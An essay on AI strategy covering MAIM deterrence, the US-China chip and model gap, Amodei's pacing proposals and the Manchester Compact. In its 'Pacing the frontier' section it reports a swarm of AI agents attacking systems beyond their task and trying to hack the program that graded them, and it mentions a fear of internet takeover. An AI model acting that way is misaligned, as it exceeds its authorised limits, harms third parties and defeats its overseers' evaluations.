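*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, threatened rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing datacenters. Since every government knows this, the paper argues, none should dare to start. It calls this deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on what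 would provoke each level of response, let rivals see into their datacenters, and build those datacenters far from cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for it to finish. Two months earlier, according to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper, had bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". A president who read only the advertisement would probably have favored a Manhattan Project, but the two positions are not quite contradictory, since the paper also urges states to compete through chips, drones and ordinary uses of AI.

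IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore sabotage the American project.
3. The United States will back down to avoid a world war.

If each of the three premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 34%.

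The first premise holds only if Chinese leaders believe in something close to a god in a box, and their published plans give little sign that they do. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart, which makes it hard for either to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could let the leader leap ahead even if it starts only months in front.

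Hendrycks and colleagues support the second premise with two historical examples. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. These examples show that frightened people consider preventive attacks. But nobody carried out either attack, and both the Soviet Union and China got the bomb.

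A government also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the plan requires. Another critic, David Abecassis, says a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

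If the recursion takes years, rivals have time to sabotage it, but they also have time to catch up by ordinary means, so they have less reason to risk a war. Deterrence works best if the recursion is fast enough to be decisive but slow enough for spies to notice, and nobody knows whether it will be.

Hendrycks and Khoja make the more modest defense that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage may choose less dangerous methods, or spend money on protecting its datacenters instead of on research. They also say that states will want to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone writes about it, so it is better to have rules.

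Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI would rather stop the race by agreement. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. Supporters of the plan need only believe that building superintelligence too early could be a catastrophe for everyone, not that the winner of the race would rule the world. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because militaries want the abilities it would ban and neither side could check on the other. The MIRI researchers' answer is to make verification central to the agreement, so both groups need ways for governments to inspect each other's computing.

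### Dan Wang's objection

Dan Wang says he is "not a skeptic of AI", only of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He compares arguments based on that idea to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite payoff outweighs every other consideration, but he says that with AI nobody knows whether the infinite payoff would be good or bad.

He expects Chinese laboratories to follow any American breakthrough closely, since they are behind "but not by years". He writes that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States will lose its monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb. The atomic monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and the United States did not use it to take over the world.

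Wang also thinks America's other advantages may not last. Many of the world's AI researchers earned their degrees in China and could go home because of American immigration policy or to be near their families. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Caltech professor who went on to build missiles for China. Another worry is electricity, since China's generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024.

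Even a lasting lead in models might not decide the outcome, because countries also have to put AI to use. Wang sees little sign that American laboratories have thought about the legal and political changes this would require. China's Communist Party specializes in campaigns that involve the whole of society, and Chinese companies are putting AI into robots and production lines. He suspects that Americans may use AI to make more slide decks and lawsuits, while China, as the world's manufacturer, could use it to make more drones and munitions.

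Wang would therefore replace "winning the AI race" with "winning the AI future". For the United States, that means building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and helping companies and workers use the technology. Someone who believes in the god in a box will consider this irrelevant, because a superintelligence could presumably design the power plants. Wang's best reply is that American physicists were far ahead on the atomic bomb in 1945, but their rivals caught up before the lead proved decisive.

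### How far behind is China?

Evidence from 2026 supports Wang on models but not on datacenters. In November, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That month, the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the lead at nine months, up from a range of three to six. He reported that Washington and the American laboratories were moving to stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips, the rental of chips abroad by Chinese firms, and the training of Chinese models on American models' answers.

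The gap in computing is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia in satellite photographs. The cooling indicates how much power the buildings can use, and the power indicates how many chips they can hold. They estimated that the site was running the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI datacenter, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate has a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

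Two sites can't stand in for two countries, but company-wide figures support the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think export controls make it unlikely to catch up. The controls appear to be doing what their supporters wanted, but they have not yet kept Chinese models more than about a year behind.

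*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's electricity could help to narrow the gap. But Horinger already has plenty of power and still lags because of its chips. Wang's warning about electricity will matter more once chips stop being the main shortage.

The importance of these numbers depends on which picture is right. If one brilliant system is enough, a nine-month lead could be decisive, and the number of chips hardly matters once that system exists. If power comes from millions of copies, the number of chips matters even when both sides have the same model. For example, a country with 7% of its rival's chips could run about 3.5 million copies to the rival's 50 million.

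That disadvantage may only keep a country with fewer chips about a year behind, though. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a fourteenth of the chips could run 50 million copies of today's best model in a little over a year, provided it could build a model that good. By then its rival would be running a better model, so the country would still be behind in both quality and number of copies.

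None of this shows a single laboratory or country pulling away in the way the "god in a box" picture requires. The American lead seems to have grown by a few months, but the United States had far more chips and was restricting China's access to them, so this growth would be expected even without an intelligence explosion.

American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a study of this by the Republican chairs of two House committees. Companies using the models include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They like the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize.

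The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Their report strongly supports Wang's view that use matters as well as ability, because a slightly worse model can become hard to replace once businesses build it into their products. It also fits Krier's expectation that customers will choose cheaper models for much of their work.

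### The geniuses and national security

Amodei also wants to deny chips to China, but his argument depends on when the country of geniuses arrives. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he added that the "critical period" for building the country of geniuses would very likely fall within those years, so there was no reason to help China's AI industry during them. Withholding chips could matter enormously if the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, but it would probably matter less if it arrives in 2045, because China would have had about two decades to build its own chip factories.

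In 2024 he had proposed a wider plan, an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly together and restrict their rivals' access to chips. The members would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits for becoming democratic. Countries that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, he again called for a coalition of democracies that shares supply chains and keeps adversaries out of them.

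In policy, Amodei sometimes borrows from the "God in a box" picture. Hendrycks and Khoja quote him as writing that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This is the argument for a decisive strategic advantage, and it is hard to reconcile with his 2024 footnote playing down self-improvement. He may have changed his mind, but it matters which kind of lead he is assuming, because a lead that grows by itself justifies much harsher measures than one rivals can close.

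Calling a product a national security matter also affects the company that sells it. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. If the models are anything like a country of geniuses, a government will want to control who can use them.

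### Pacing the frontier

By September 2026, Amodei was worried about speed as well as China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to Hugging Face. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

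The incident bears directly on whether a country of geniuses would ever act together, because these agents did, and for a purpose their owner had not chosen. It involved only one swarm working on one task, but it makes the hostile country in his January thought experiment look less far-fetched.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying AI for signs of deception would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways, so he believes researchers could put an extra year or two to good use. He proposed three steps:

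1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and check that they comply.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit the models to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. A fourth principle would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and a fifth would let the government block a dangerous model, even one used only internally. He still opposed a full pause, mainly because he did not want authoritarian states to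 build powerful AI first.

The fourth principle, the most specific, would require a company that develops a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The delay would slow the feedback loop that might turn a country of geniuses into a god, but customers could use the model during that time.

Acting alone, Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment, and said it would try a 14-day waiting period. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what such measures would achieve.

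| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the rise | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will start training in January with better methods than it had in November. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and prevents that model, the most capable one for research, from being used in research.

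These numbers are approximate because they come from a model that underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. That figure also measures only lost time. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect its model better and improve its behavior, and six weeks of good security work could be worth more than three days.

The AI Futures Project's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time the world needs to reduce the risk. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would reduce it greatly, whereas Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, the United States could delay for a few months and stay ahead, but a delay of many years would require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United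 States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei's and Lifland's policies therefore differ partly because they disagree about how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe, and measuring China's datacenters can't settle that disagreement.

### Policy without either picture

People who reject both pictures tend to propose policies that would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Wang's program of power plants, factories and training is one example. China's larger AI+ Initiative is another, because its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population. Its planners compare AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

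In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants the government to address the harms AI is already causing by enforcing the law and holding companies liable for their products. He cites Lina Khan, who argues that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive. Danzig's audits for AI systems and the DeepMind researchers' deposits for AI agents are similar measures. All of these require someone to be answerable for each system, and they work whether or not the system is a genius.

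*Resilience* means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents rather than trying to prevent them all. It competes with *nonproliferation*, which keeps dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues favor nonproliferation because they think attackers have the advantage. A new virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a vaccine, and the software that runs power grids and waterworks can go unpatched for years or decades.

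Open-weight models limit how long nonproliferation can work. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could find thousands of flaws in supposedly secure software. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind and their developers keep publishing them, anyone might be able to download something comparable between October 2026 and April 2027. The lag could be longer for hacking than for other abilities, and a Chinese company could decide not to publish. But on these figures, withholding a model delays public access to its abilities by about a year at most. The value of that delay depends on how many flaws people repair in the meantime, so nonproliferation and software repair depend on each other more than their supporters usually admit.

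Resilience measures such as better hospitals and faster software repairs would help against a criminal with one copy of a clever model, but they would do much less against a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Someone who rejects the god in a box and relies on resilience instead will therefore be less protected if that judgement is wrong.

### Who gains from the grand pictures

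The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and James O'Sullivan, writing in the magazine Noema, both charge that grand pictures of AI serve the companies that promote them. Transformer gives detailed examples. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay urging a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and datacenters.

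The "country of geniuses" framing has attracted the same criticism. Quartz counted the phrase 12 times in Amodei's January essay and wrote that the essay also reads as "a positioning statement". Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his pacing proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the industry and preparing to go public. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the law backs them, whereas an evaluator working inside Anthropic for a fifth of what the staff earn would eventually apply for a job there.

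The obvious reply is that a company that wanted to avoid trouble would not describe its product as a threat to civilization. In June 2026 Amodei said that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November essay partly met Karpf's objections by asking for a law requiring embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and that he doesn't think obeying safety rules should protect a company from lawsuits. These positions would expose Anthropic to considerable costs, but they don't prove that the company has nothing to gain, because the costs would be relatively higher for a smaller competitor.

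People without a grand picture of AI can also argue from self-interest. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Companies that want to avoid regulation can call AI a normal technology as easily as they can invoke a race with China. A claim deserves careful checking when the people making it stand to profit, but it still has to be checked against the facts about chips, models and jobs.

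In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Despite its name, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, which are all familiar to banks (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The renaming also means that American officials can now use "superintelligence" for ordinary AI software, such as a program that sorts mail, which may make it harder to discuss superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

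### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a policy that draws on several pictures. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. This is Good's argument and the first step towards a god in a box. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

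The document's contents are less dramatic than the warning. Independent checks resemble the outside testing that Amodei wants for his "country of geniuses". Disclosing incidents and keeping people in charge would suit Narayanan and Kapoor, and beneficial use is compatible with Wang's emphasis on putting AI to work. Governments that disagree about what AI will become could therefore sign the same document for different reasons.

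The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could at least bring together the two countries whose agreement Lifland considers essential. But a commitment to human control means little until governments decide how much AI research a machine may do by itself and how to check compliance. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. If Amodei's dates are right, the country of geniuses could arrive while the G20 is still negotiating, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that there is time for both the international principles and a British law.
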